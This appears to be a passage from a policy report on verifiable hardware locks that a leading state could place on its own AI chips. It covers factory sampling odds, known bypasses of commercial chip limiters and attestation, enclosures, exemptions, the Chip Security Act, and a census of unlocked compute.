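2. Each major bloc keeps someone at every plant, alongside cameras, access controls and background checks on the staff.
3. Chips from each production line go at random to different test sites, where someone other than the manufacturer tests them.
4. Finished parts travel between plants in tamper-evident packaging.
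5. Examiners take a random sample, for example one device in 1,000, and test its behaviour and its reaction to tampering. They also image some of the sampled chips to compare their circuits with the design.
6. Customers receive a random mixture of the remaining devices, so that nobody can arrange to buy a compromised batch.

The verification process would be public, and intelligence agencies would earn rewards for finding ways to defeat it. Secrecy would add little protection, because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway. Aarne and Petrie judge that defeating several of its layers at once would be extremely difficult, even for a small number of chips.

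The last step, random distribution, gives less protection in the leader's offer, because the leader buys all the locked chips and so would own any compromised one. It would help if the same locked chips also went to buyers in other countries. If the leader received one in four devices from a shared pool, it would have to make about 4,000 altered chips to end up with 1,000, and the rival could buy some of the others and take them apart.

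Imaging a chip cannot show whether the leader kept a copy of its private key. With a copy, the leader could forge the chip's attestations. Baker and colleagues list the secure creation of these keys among the problems that arise when the designer is also a suspect. One answer is for each chip to create its own key in front of witnesses and never release it. But if the chip's random number generator had a flaw like the one in Dual_EC, the leader could later work out every key, so the generator needs as much scrutiny as the lock.

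### What a sample can catch

If examiners pick one chip in 1,000 at random, each altered chip has a 99.9% chance of escaping inspection. With n altered chips, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ. A footnote in Aarne and Petrie's report gives this formula but mislabels it as the chance of catching none. The table uses the example fleet and the forbidden 145-day run.

| Altered chips | What the leader could do with them | Chance of catching at least one if examiners take 1 in 1,000 | Chance if they take 1 in 100 |
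|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perhaps copy a finished model | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | Perhaps copy a finished model | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Finish the forbidden run in about 40 years | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | Finish it in about 4 years | Over 99.99% | Practically certain |
| 40,000 | Finish it in about a year | Practically certain | Practically certain |

Sampling therefore protects a limit on large training runs very well, at least at first. A leader that wanted to finish the forbidden run within a year would have to alter about 40,000 chips, and sampling would almost certainly catch at least one. But at the threefold yearly improvement used earlier, after three years the leader could train the same model in a year on about 1,500 altered chips, and the chance of catching one would drop to about 77%. Examining one chip in 100 would make detection nearly certain again. For the example fleet, this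 would destroy 1,000 chips instead of 100 and cost about $30 million instead of $3 million, which is still only 1% of the fleet's price.

Petrie and Aarne report that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips over 54 days, while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips over 56 days. A one-in-1,000 sample would almost certainly catch a cheat who altered as many chips as Meta used, but it would have about a 13% chance of missing one who altered only as many as DeepSeek used.

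Inspecting a sample of chips does almost nothing to protect a single model. A rule might require a finished model to stay on locked chips that limit its use. Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device might be enough to extract the model. To have an even chance of finding that device, examiners would have to destroy half of all the chips. Harack and colleagues likewise conclude that inspecting finished chips cannot guard against a danger that requires only one of them. The leader's offer will therefore be easier to believe if breaking it takes thousands of chips.

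These figures optimistically assume that examiners recognise every altered chip they examine. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying it, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. To image a chip completely, examiners strip off its layers one by one and scan each with an electron microscope. They must then check that the layout matches the published circuit, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

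Speeding up the examination can make altered chips harder to recognize. Baker and colleagues suggest that examiners could strip many copies of a chip at the same time, each down to a different layer. But if a chip has 100 layers and the leader has altered only one, each altered chip in the sample has just a one-in-100 chance of being examined at that layer. With a one-in-1,000 sample, the chance of catching at least one of 10,000 altered chips would fall from near certainty to about 10%. Baker and colleagues also suggest scanning only the security circuits, which would let examiners check every relevant layer of every sampled chip in reasonable time.

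Harack and colleagues point out that examiners can reliably image simpler chips with much larger features, though such chips are slower. The guarantee processor might not need to be fast. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it could recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell, a recent AI chip, with roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power. A processor made with older technology might manage this, but it would have more trouble keeping up with the traffic between chips.

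The accelerator itself would then go unexamined, so the leader could lie about its speed. A meter that counted clock cycles would record too little work, just as a cap set in hours would allow more work if the chips got faster. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones, or scanning a few to work out how much they can do per cycle.

### How commercial locks have held up

Chips that leave the factory in good order then spend years in the leader's hands. The closest commercial example of a lock on a particular kind of computation is Nvidia's mining limiter. In February 2021 Nvidia announced that its RTX 3060 graphics card would run at about half speed when it detected the calculations for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. The company hoped miners would leave the cards to gamers, and said a secure exchange between the chip, its firmware and its driver software would keep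 the limit in place.

The following month Nvidia released a test version of the driver that removed the limit in some configurations. It said it had included internal development code by mistake, and withdrew the driver. Nvidia then introduced a revised limiter. By August 2021 a mining program could reach about 70% of full speed on the newer cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of them. Nobody published the cost of this work, but any miner could download the programs.

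The leader would have far more resources than the miners, who were private software developers with a modest commercial motive. The accidental release may be more worrying, though, because it shows how easily a maker can undo its own lock with an official update. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip's designer normally has the authority to sign firmware, and that the rival would have to make sure the leader could not abuse that authority. The keyholders' signing rules would therefore also have to cover firmware updates.

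Nvidia's confidential computing, the system behind the H100's protected area and signed statements, is closer to what the offer needs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a customer can check those statements remotely, but that trust in them rests on a chain of signatures leading back to the manufacturer. That suits a bank renting computers from a cloud company, but the rival would have to trust the industry it suspects. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM and Ohio State University, describe parts of Nvidia's system as proprietary and undocumented, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify its security.

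The leading state's physical possession of the chips is also a problem. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 encrypts data travelling to and from its host computer but not its own memory or its fast links to other chips. The next generation encrypts both, but the remote check still depends on the host because it combines a statement from the Nvidia chip with one from the host's processor, which is made by a company such as Intel or AMD.

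In October 2025 researchers showed how much that dependence matters. They built a device from ordinary electronic parts for less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). With physical access to a server, they used it to extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, including keys that sign attestations on fully updated machines. They could then run AI work outside Nvidia's protection while the remote check still passed. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that whole industries rely on the Nvidia, AMD and Intel systems, including finance and defence contractors.

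The makers did not claim to protect against such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges the attack and says the company plans no fix, because physical attacks are outside what its protection covers. Intel took a similar position. Petrie and Aarne had noted six months earlier that Nvidia did not claim its system could resist sophisticated physical tampering either. Researchers who build on these products often accept the same limit. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to prove properties of large AI models, assumes that Nvidia's hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks.

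The $1,000 figure excludes the researchers' skill and time, and a purpose-built lock might not need to rely on the host processor at all. But a product that a university team can defeat with cheap equipment and access to the server cannot constrain a state that owns every server. The leader could use commercial attestation as an interim measure, but the rival should treat its reports as the leader's own statements, made somewhat harder to fake.

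### Sealing and inspecting the installed chips

A stronger lock needs an enclosure made for the purpose. The best existing ones protect hardware security modules. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such equipment, all made by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think states could probably defeat today's best enclosures, and cannot estimate what that would cost per device. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let air or liquid through for cooling.

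The designers would have to choose between an enclosure that records tampering and one that reacts to it. A record of tampering could deter a leader that wants to cheat secretly, but not one that has decided to abandon the agreement openly. Petrie and Aarne imagine such a leader putting thousands of experts to work on removing the locks. To stop them, the enclosure would have to destroy the chip before anyone could reach the lock, for example by sending a damaging voltage through the chip's circuits. It would need sensors, and a battery to keep them working when someone cuts the power.

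Maintenance limits how tightly anyone can seal a data centre. Meta's 54-day Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware faults. An enclosure around a whole rack of chips would be quicker to design than one for each chip, but the leader would want to open it more often, and one breach would expose every chip inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack could keep working after a few failures. Aarne and Petrie would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, because otherwise the leader could report healthy chips as broken and keep them.

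Inspectors can look for tampering without destroying chips, so sampling is easier than at the factory. If the leader had tampered with 1% of the fleet, inspecting 300 chips at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it had tampered with 40%, inspecting ten would give a 99% chance. These figures assume that the inspectors can recognise tampering, that they choose the chips themselves from a complete list, and that the leader has no time to swap them. They also assume that the seals work, and Petrie and Aarne warn that some Cold War seals apparently did not.

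Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to be needed intensively during installation, and later only for repairs, random checks and surprise visits. Between visits, cameras could monitor the racks, and each chip could log when it lost power. The rival could also challenge every chip every few seconds, as a server does in a location check. A chip taken to a workshop would miss these challenges, unless the leader had copied its key at the factory and used another machine to answer.

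None of these technical checks is ready for use against a state. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to get around both the security features inside chips and the devices attached to them until researchers make substantial progress. Checks that rely on people, such as protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with engineers, could start much sooner. Their value depends on how many people the cheating requires and how loyal those people are. Petrie and Aarne mention that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the company's emissions fraud, and think a state could use hundreds of people in a secret effort to defeat the lock. Altering 40,000 chips would probably take hundreds of people, any of whom might talk, while copying a single model might take only a few.

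## Limiting the risk to the leader's own security and industry

A more effective lock puts the leader at greater risk. If the chips cannot run without foreign signatures, anyone who can withhold those signatures, or break the part that checks them, can stop the leader's data centres, some of which handle hospital records, bank payments and military planning. The leader can reduce this risk in several ways, but nearly all of them also make the lock less useful to the rival.

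### How a locked data centre could stop

The obvious way for the rival to stop the leader's chips is to refuse to sign licence extensions and let the licences run out. Under the two-of-three extension rule, this would work only if the neutral party also refused. Key theft is less of a danger, because a stolen key cannot stop the chips.

A hacker might be able to shut down the leader's chips without a key. Every locked chip would run the same checking code, so one fault in it could stop them all. The clock inside each chip is a likely target. Designers would include it to stop the leader from stockpiling licences, but an attacker who set the clocks forward a month could make every current licence appear expired.

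Accidents can do similar damage. In December 2018 an expired digital certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people on the British network O2. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals, airlines and banks. In both cases the damage spread because many machines relied on one small component, as the leader's chips would rely on the lock.

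Foreign-held keys would also complicate repairs. If foreign keyholders must sign firmware updates, the leader has to reveal a flaw in its chips to the rival before fixing it, and the rival could exploit the flaw in the meantime. Confining the lock to a small guarantee processor would help, since the leader could then sign updates to everything else alone. Fixes to the guarantee processor would still need the rival's signature.

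### Slower expiry and a guaranteed minimum

The leader can avoid a sudden shutdown by staggering the dates on which its chips' licences expire. If the licences for all 100,000 chips in the example fleet end on the same day, one refusal to renew them stops the whole fleet. With 30 daily batches, a refusal would stop about 3% of the fleet each day, and the leader could move hospitals' and banks' computing to the chips that expire last. The rival would lose only a modest amount of control, because the shrinking fleet could do about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations during those 30 days, a tenth of the forbidden 145-day run.

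A grace period is a bigger concession by the rival. If chips kept running at full speed for 60 days after their licences lapsed, the fleet could do 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, or 41% of the forbidden run, on top of whatever the last licence allowed. If the chips instead slowed steadily to 11% of normal speed over the 60 days, the fleet could do 23% of the run. The leader would still have two months to settle the dispute or rearrange its services, so a gradual slowdown looks like the better compromise for both sides.

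Some computing could also stay on permanently. The compromise described earlier, which exempts a tenth of the chips, would leave the leader about 11% of its capacity. That protects essential services only if the leader knows which chips they run on. A hospital that rents computing from a commercial cloud company usually does not know which ones it uses, so the company would have to reserve the protected chips for such customers in advance. Raising the minimum to 30% would make the leader much safer, but it would also let the leader run AI research assistants on nearly a third of its fleet without asking permission.

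### Locking only the research chips

The leader could lock only the chips it uses to develop AI, not those that serve customers. If the foreign key holders refused permission, research would halt while hospitals and banks could keep using AI. But the same chips often do both jobs, and an AI company can switch them from one to the other in a day. A forbidden training run would take 145 days divided by the share of the fleet free to work on it. At the threefold yearly improvement used earlier, training a model of the same ability would take a ninth as long two years later.

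| Share of the fleet without a lock | Time to finish the forbidden run now | Time for an equally capable model two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.9 years | 322 days |
| 10% | 4 years | 161 days |
| 25% | 19 months | 64 days |
| 50% | 289 days | 32 days |

Most leaders would want to leave well over half of their chips for customers, so a research-only lock would barely slow a determined cheat. The leader could instead put the customer-serving chips under a permanent baseline ruleset that allows only approved models. But it would then need foreign approval for every new model it wanted to sell, and its companies would probably see that as more intrusive than a limit on training.

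### Exempting the military

Any leader would want to exempt its armed forces, because no defence ministry would choose to run its planning on computers that a likely enemy can stop. The rival would have the strongest reason to withhold its signature during a crisis, when the leader needed those computers most. The leader might even take a refusal then as preparation for an attack, and an exemption removes that source of escalation.

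A general military exemption would also cover the work that the rival fears most, such as hunting for missile submarines, designing missile defences and building cyberweapons. A lock with such an exemption would be almost worthless as a sovereignty guarantee. It could still work for a time as a balance-of-power guarantee, which depends on the total amount of computing outside the lock. With 5% of the fleet, the armed forces would need almost eight years to finish the forbidden run if they started today, but less than a year if they started two years from now.

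The rival would also have trouble checking the size of the exempt share, because military data centres are secret and foreign inspectors could not count the chips inside. The exemption would be easy to stretch as well. The Pentagon already buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and a company with a defence contract could describe a commercial training run as military work. A military that relies on autonomous systems will probably want many more AI chips, and each increase would widen the exemption. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, the Pentagon plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, although support in Congress is uncertain.

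Nuclear inspections have a similar gap. The standard safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as fuel for submarine reactors. The state must still tell the inspectors how much it has withdrawn. A chip agreement could require the leader to declare its number of exempt chips and could cap that number. The rival could then compare the declaration with the number of chips that left the factories, although this would require an accurate count of those chips.

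Narrower exemptions would do less harm. The leader could exempt only the chips inside weapons such as drones and ships, because those chips are scattered and hard to combine for a training run. Chips in military data centres could carry a ruleset that blocks very large training runs but never expires, so the rival could not shut them down by refusing to sign. The rival would lose its means of responding to a breach, and the cap could tighten only on a schedule written in at the start. This version needs the full ruleset hardware, which nobody has built, and at least some way for a neutral inspector to check the seals in a secret building. It is probably the least bad compromise, but a defence ministry might still reject it.

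### China's complaint about the H20

No government has had to decide on an offer like this, but government and company reactions to much weaker forms of foreign control give some idea of how they might respond.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a system's normal protections. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would allow this.

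The regulator's statement contained no technical finding about the H20. According to Xinhua (2025), it relied on a claim that American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) attributes the summons mainly to those American proposals. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and had suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese-made chips.

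The summons was not a penalty, and the laws it cited allowed fines of at most 500,000 yuan, a small sum for a company of Nvidia's size. A formal security review would have been more serious. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in 2023, and Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. If the leader applied the same standard to its own chips, it could not allow a foreign key in any hospital, bank or government office. The leader would also be accepting a switch that it knew existed, and its chips would need the rival's consent to keep running, whereas China was reacting to a switch that may not exist.

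### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia replied publicly a few days later with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that building in a way to disable chips remotely would help hackers and undermine trust in American technology. The company says its processors are in equipment including medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

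Part of this argument does not apply to the leader's offer. Nvidia objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, whereas the leader would publish the lock and agree to it. Also, most of the equipment on the list contains chips that are outside data centres, and the lock could exclude them. But Nvidia's main technical objection, that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, applies in full. Spreading the keys among several parties helps against theft and refusal, but not against a fault in the code that every chip shares.

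Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that it could decrypt messages with legal permission. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat this arrangement, even though the chip's design was secret. Each message carried a field that identified the key, and the receiving chip checked the field with a 16-bit checksum. Such a checksum has only about 65,000 possible values, so a user could try random fields until a false one passed, and then send encrypted messages that the government could not decrypt. A similar failure in a chip lock would matter more to the rival than to the leader, because it would let the leader, as the owner of the chips, escape the rival's control.

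Nvidia has since accepted more tracking. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relayed an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this" but had never put it in writing. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

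On 30 November Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify where chips are and whether they are genuine. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, though it does not send data directly to Nvidia and cannot find smuggled chips by itself. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply. The requirement does not let anyone switch a chip off, so Nvidia has changed its position on tracking but not on kill switches.

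### The Chip Security Act

The requirements that Foster discussed come from the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. The bill is meant to stop smugglers from diverting exported AI chips to countries such as China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* carried a report that the first version did not rule out remote kill switches. Later versions include language against reading the bill as allowing them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

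The most detailed later text is Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June for the House version of the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on every covered chip that a company exports, so that the company can show that nobody has diverted it. Inspections, signed inventories from a reliable company and timed replies to a trusted server would all qualify.

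It then lists things the section does not direct the department to do, including requiring a kill switch or a geofence (a control that disables a chip outside a set area), requiring physical changes to hardware for location checks, and applying any of the rules to chips in the United States. The clause does not forbid the department from requiring kill switches, and another clause preserves its other enforcement powers. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, therefore goes too far in describing the clause as an explicit ban on kill switches.

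The last exclusion matters most for the leader's offer, because the Act covers chips that leave the country and the offer concerns chips that stay. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could keep optional records of every exported chip's location and user, and that these might later help to verify a treaty. The records would not include the leader's own data centres, which a rival would most want to see. Another provision, in Huizenga's text, could be more useful. It requires regular studies of how easily owners could tamper with the mechanisms, with an estimate of what large-scale tampering would cost. Designers of a lock against states currently lack such figures.

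By early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved including it in the final defence bill, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Her sources said the bills had changed little, but negotiators had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending.

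### Critics and defenders of on-chip controls

Critics have concerns besides sabotage. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra warns of "function creep", in which a government uses a tool beyond its original purpose. For example, police may adopt facial recognition to find missing children and then use it for mass surveillance. A government able to monitor and stop AI chips might use that power against inconvenient companies or to favour others. She also expects other countries to respond to American controls by building their own chip industries, which would make the controls pointless but leave the surveillance in place.

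That last worry has a precedent. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, recalls that in 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. The author voted for the 1998 measure and now thinks it damaged the American satellite industry. He says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. That increase has several causes, including American export limits, so it is weak evidence about tracking features.

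Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that tracking is not a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund argues that a timed reply only shows a chip's location to within about 50 miles, reveals nothing about what the chip is computing and cannot affect its performance. It notes that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100. It also argues that better tracking would add customers, by letting the United States sell to countries it might otherwise refuse for fear of smuggling.

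This is a reasonable defence of the Act, but it doesn't apply to foreign-held keys, because tracking leaves the chip running, while the lock in the leader's offer must be able to stop it. Defenders of such locks rely instead on an open design, several keyholders and permissions that nobody can withdraw. These measures address secrecy and abuse by one party but not shared faults, and nobody has tested them on a working fleet.

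Some of Vipra's objections also weaken when a state locks its own chips. Her main worry is that the United States would control everyone else's computing, and the offer would do the opposite. Function creep remains a problem, because the leader's government could use the same lock against its own companies. Another of her points becomes more important. She observes that if a state can require locks, nobody can verify that it does not also make chips without them. She adds that trust comes before international agreements rather than resulting from them. Fearon's argument, by contrast, implies that a binding limit is worth most to states that don't trust each other. The offer depends on his view being right at least some of the time.

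### Whether the United States would accept a limit

The United States is the most likely leader, and its current government opposes limits on its own AI. The Associated Press and CBS News reported in September 2026 that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 3 December he signed a law to speed up approval of energy and infrastructure projects. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the White House expects the law to allow more data centres, and that Trump has repeatedly called AI critical to keeping America the world's preeminent power. A lock designed to reassure China would require him to give up part of that advantage.

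Trump has accepted one kind of restraint, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with the heads of six technology companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Companies could leave the voluntary accord at any time, no court can enforce it, and its reported terms give foreign governments no role, so it would do nothing to solve a rival's commitment problem. It might still help slightly if outside auditors became a normal part of AI development, because a lock would need people with that experience.

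Congress is more willing to regulate chips, but almost only those that go abroad. Besides the Chip Security Act, Eastland describes a measure to block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and a new Commerce Department rule against Chinese firms' use of large overseas clusters. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and that the scandal strengthened support in both parties for tighter export controls. A proposal to let Beijing help decide when American data centres may run would have great difficulty winning support in that climate.

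A future government might think differently, particularly if it came to fear an attack on its data centres. It would probably need new legislation, because the chip rules now before Congress are based on export law and do not cover domestic chips. A formal treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that the November elections left Democrats with 56 seats, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, 11 other senators would have to join them. A later president could also withdraw from a ratified treaty. The United States ratified the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice.

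## Counting the computing capacity the lock does not reach

If a leading state accepted a lock on its own chips, nearly all the chips it already had would lack one. With enough of this uncovered compute, it could do the forbidden work without breaking a seal or stealing a key. Its rival therefore needs to know how much uncovered compute it has, beyond whatever it openly exempts for its armed forces.

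### How much there is to count

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the AI industry's computing power from company accounts, customs records and analysts' reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can do each second by the H100's figure, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million were running, since new chips take time to install.

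*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, cites Epoch AI for a total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to an owner. The total matches Epoch's count of H100-equivalents, so it almost certainly measures capacity, not the number of physical chips. An inspector needs both figures because the two can differ. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s.

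The same page puts 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers only large systems, gives 75% and 15%. If the United States is the leader, its share is 72% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or about 14.5 million. The figure is probably well above that by now, because quarterly sales of computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

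### What a 90% lock leaves over

Suppose the leader locks 90% of its 14.5 million chips' worth of capacity. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip assumed throughout, the remaining 1.45 million could together do 5.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second and finish the forbidden run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in ten days. The assumed speed is conservative, at about a fifth of the H100's rated 8-bit speed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

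In the imaginary fleet of 100,000 chips, an unlocked tenth would need four years to complete the same run. The real stock is about 145 times as large, so the lock has to cover a much larger share of it. The last column assumes that the computing needed for a given result keeps falling by a factor of three each year.

| Share of the leader's stock with a lock | H100-equivalents without one | Time to finish the forbidden run now | Time for an equally capable model two years later |
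|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.45 million | 10 days | 1 day |
| 99% | 145,000 | 100 days | 11 days |
| 99.9% | 14,500 | 2.7 years | 111 days |
| 99.99% | 1,450 | 27 years | 3 years |

To keep the run from finishing within a year, the leader could leave no more than about 40,000 chips unlocked, so the lock would have to cover more than 99.7% of the stock. These times assume that all the unlocked chips can work on one run. In practice they would be spread across many buildings and most would be in use by customers, but even a tenth of the 1.45 million could do the run in 100 days.

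### Six kinds of uncovered compute

The largest kind is the accelerators sold before the lock began. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, these chips would make up only about 6% of the leader's stock three years after the lock began, without any action. But they would not get any slower, and 14.5 million of them could finish the forbidden run in a day. Waiting for them to become obsolete helps with a limit on total computing, which depends on shares, but does very little for a limit on the size of a single run.

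The lock also misses chips below the performance threshold. American export rules define an AI chip by its total performance, its performance for its size and whether the maker markets it for data centres. Nvidia and AMD responded with chips designed to stay within the rules, such as the H800, H20 and MI308X. Aarne and Petrie think the October 2023 version of the definition covered the right chips, because buyers then turned from legal workarounds to smuggling. But a leading state that wanted to evade its own lock could order a chip that fell just below the threshold and fill a data centre with it. One protection is to set a lower threshold for registering chips than for locking them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the registration threshold could be quite low, since a registry is cheap to run and would make it easier to bring the registered chips under closer control later.

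Consumer graphics cards would probably stay outside the lock. Aarne and Petrie note that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker than its data-centre chips for AI and may be better value, but that big companies don't use them at scale for legal and practical reasons. They would exempt the cards, make them less useful in large clusters and check a sample of distributors' sales. They think there are too few cards for anyone to build a large stockpile without attracting attention. That is true of a stockpile to match the biggest data centres, but exceeding a fixed cap would take fewer cards. If a gaming card did half the useful work of an H100, 80,000 cards could finish the forbidden run in a year, and makers sell millions of cards a year. The cards' slower connections would make such a cluster much less efficient, so the exemption looks reasonable for now, though there would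 be no practical way to recall the cards if it proved a mistake.

Cloud companies also design chips for their own use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, most of it in its own TPU chips, which equal almost 4 million H100s. A lock built only into Nvidia's products would miss all of these TPUs, and that much computing power could do the forbidden run in under four days. An inspector who looked only for sales to outside buyers would miss them too, because Google is both designer and customer, so the evidence would have to come from Google's suppliers. Epoch AI adds that Meta and Microsoft have their own chips, which it doesn't count because the two companies produce far fewer.

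Leased capacity abroad might not appear in the leader's records. Epoch's data list chips by owner, not by user, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing. An American developer could rent unlocked chips in a third country from an owner that had never agreed to the lock. A rule could require cloud companies to identify their customers, but only two of the eight proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one. The rival can also rent chips abroad. According to Epoch AI, American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, with some restrictions. If the leader's total limit is a multiple of the rival's computing, the two sides would have to agree on whether rented chips count.

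The last kind is chips that the leader reports as lost. Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can disappear from official records. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips reached China illegally in 2024. A hundred thousand H100s could finish the forbidden run in 145 days. The smugglers were private traders working against the American government, whereas a leader hiding its chips would have its own government's help.

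### Carrying out a census

Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips. They think it could achieve very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of large companies own most of the chips and already keep records for export control. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A census for the leader's offer could work like this:

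1. The two sides agree which chips to count, using a low threshold.
2. Chip designers hand over records of every chip they have sold or kept, with serial numbers. Factories and memory suppliers hand over their own delivery records, so that inspectors can compare them. Only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that leading AI chips need.
3. Owners register each chip and its location, and cloud companies list their large customers.
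4. Inspectors subtract the registered, exported and destroyed chips from the number made. The leader has to explain any difference.
5. Inspectors visit randomly chosen sites to count chips, check that the registered owner still has them and look for undeclared clusters. They can leave cameras behind to show that no chips leave.
6. The leader fits old chips with a lock, or shuts them down in a way that inspectors can check.

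The subtraction in the fourth step has to be extremely accurate. A 1% error in a stock of 14.5 million is 145,000 chips, enough to finish the forbidden run in 100 days. Public data are far less accurate than that. Epoch's estimate for Google's TPUs ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap nearly as large as the whole unlocked tenth. Inspectors with access to Google's accounts could count much more accurately, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a government might make companies falsify their records. Comparing records from several countries would help, since the leading state would find it harder to influence a Korean memory maker than an American cloud company.

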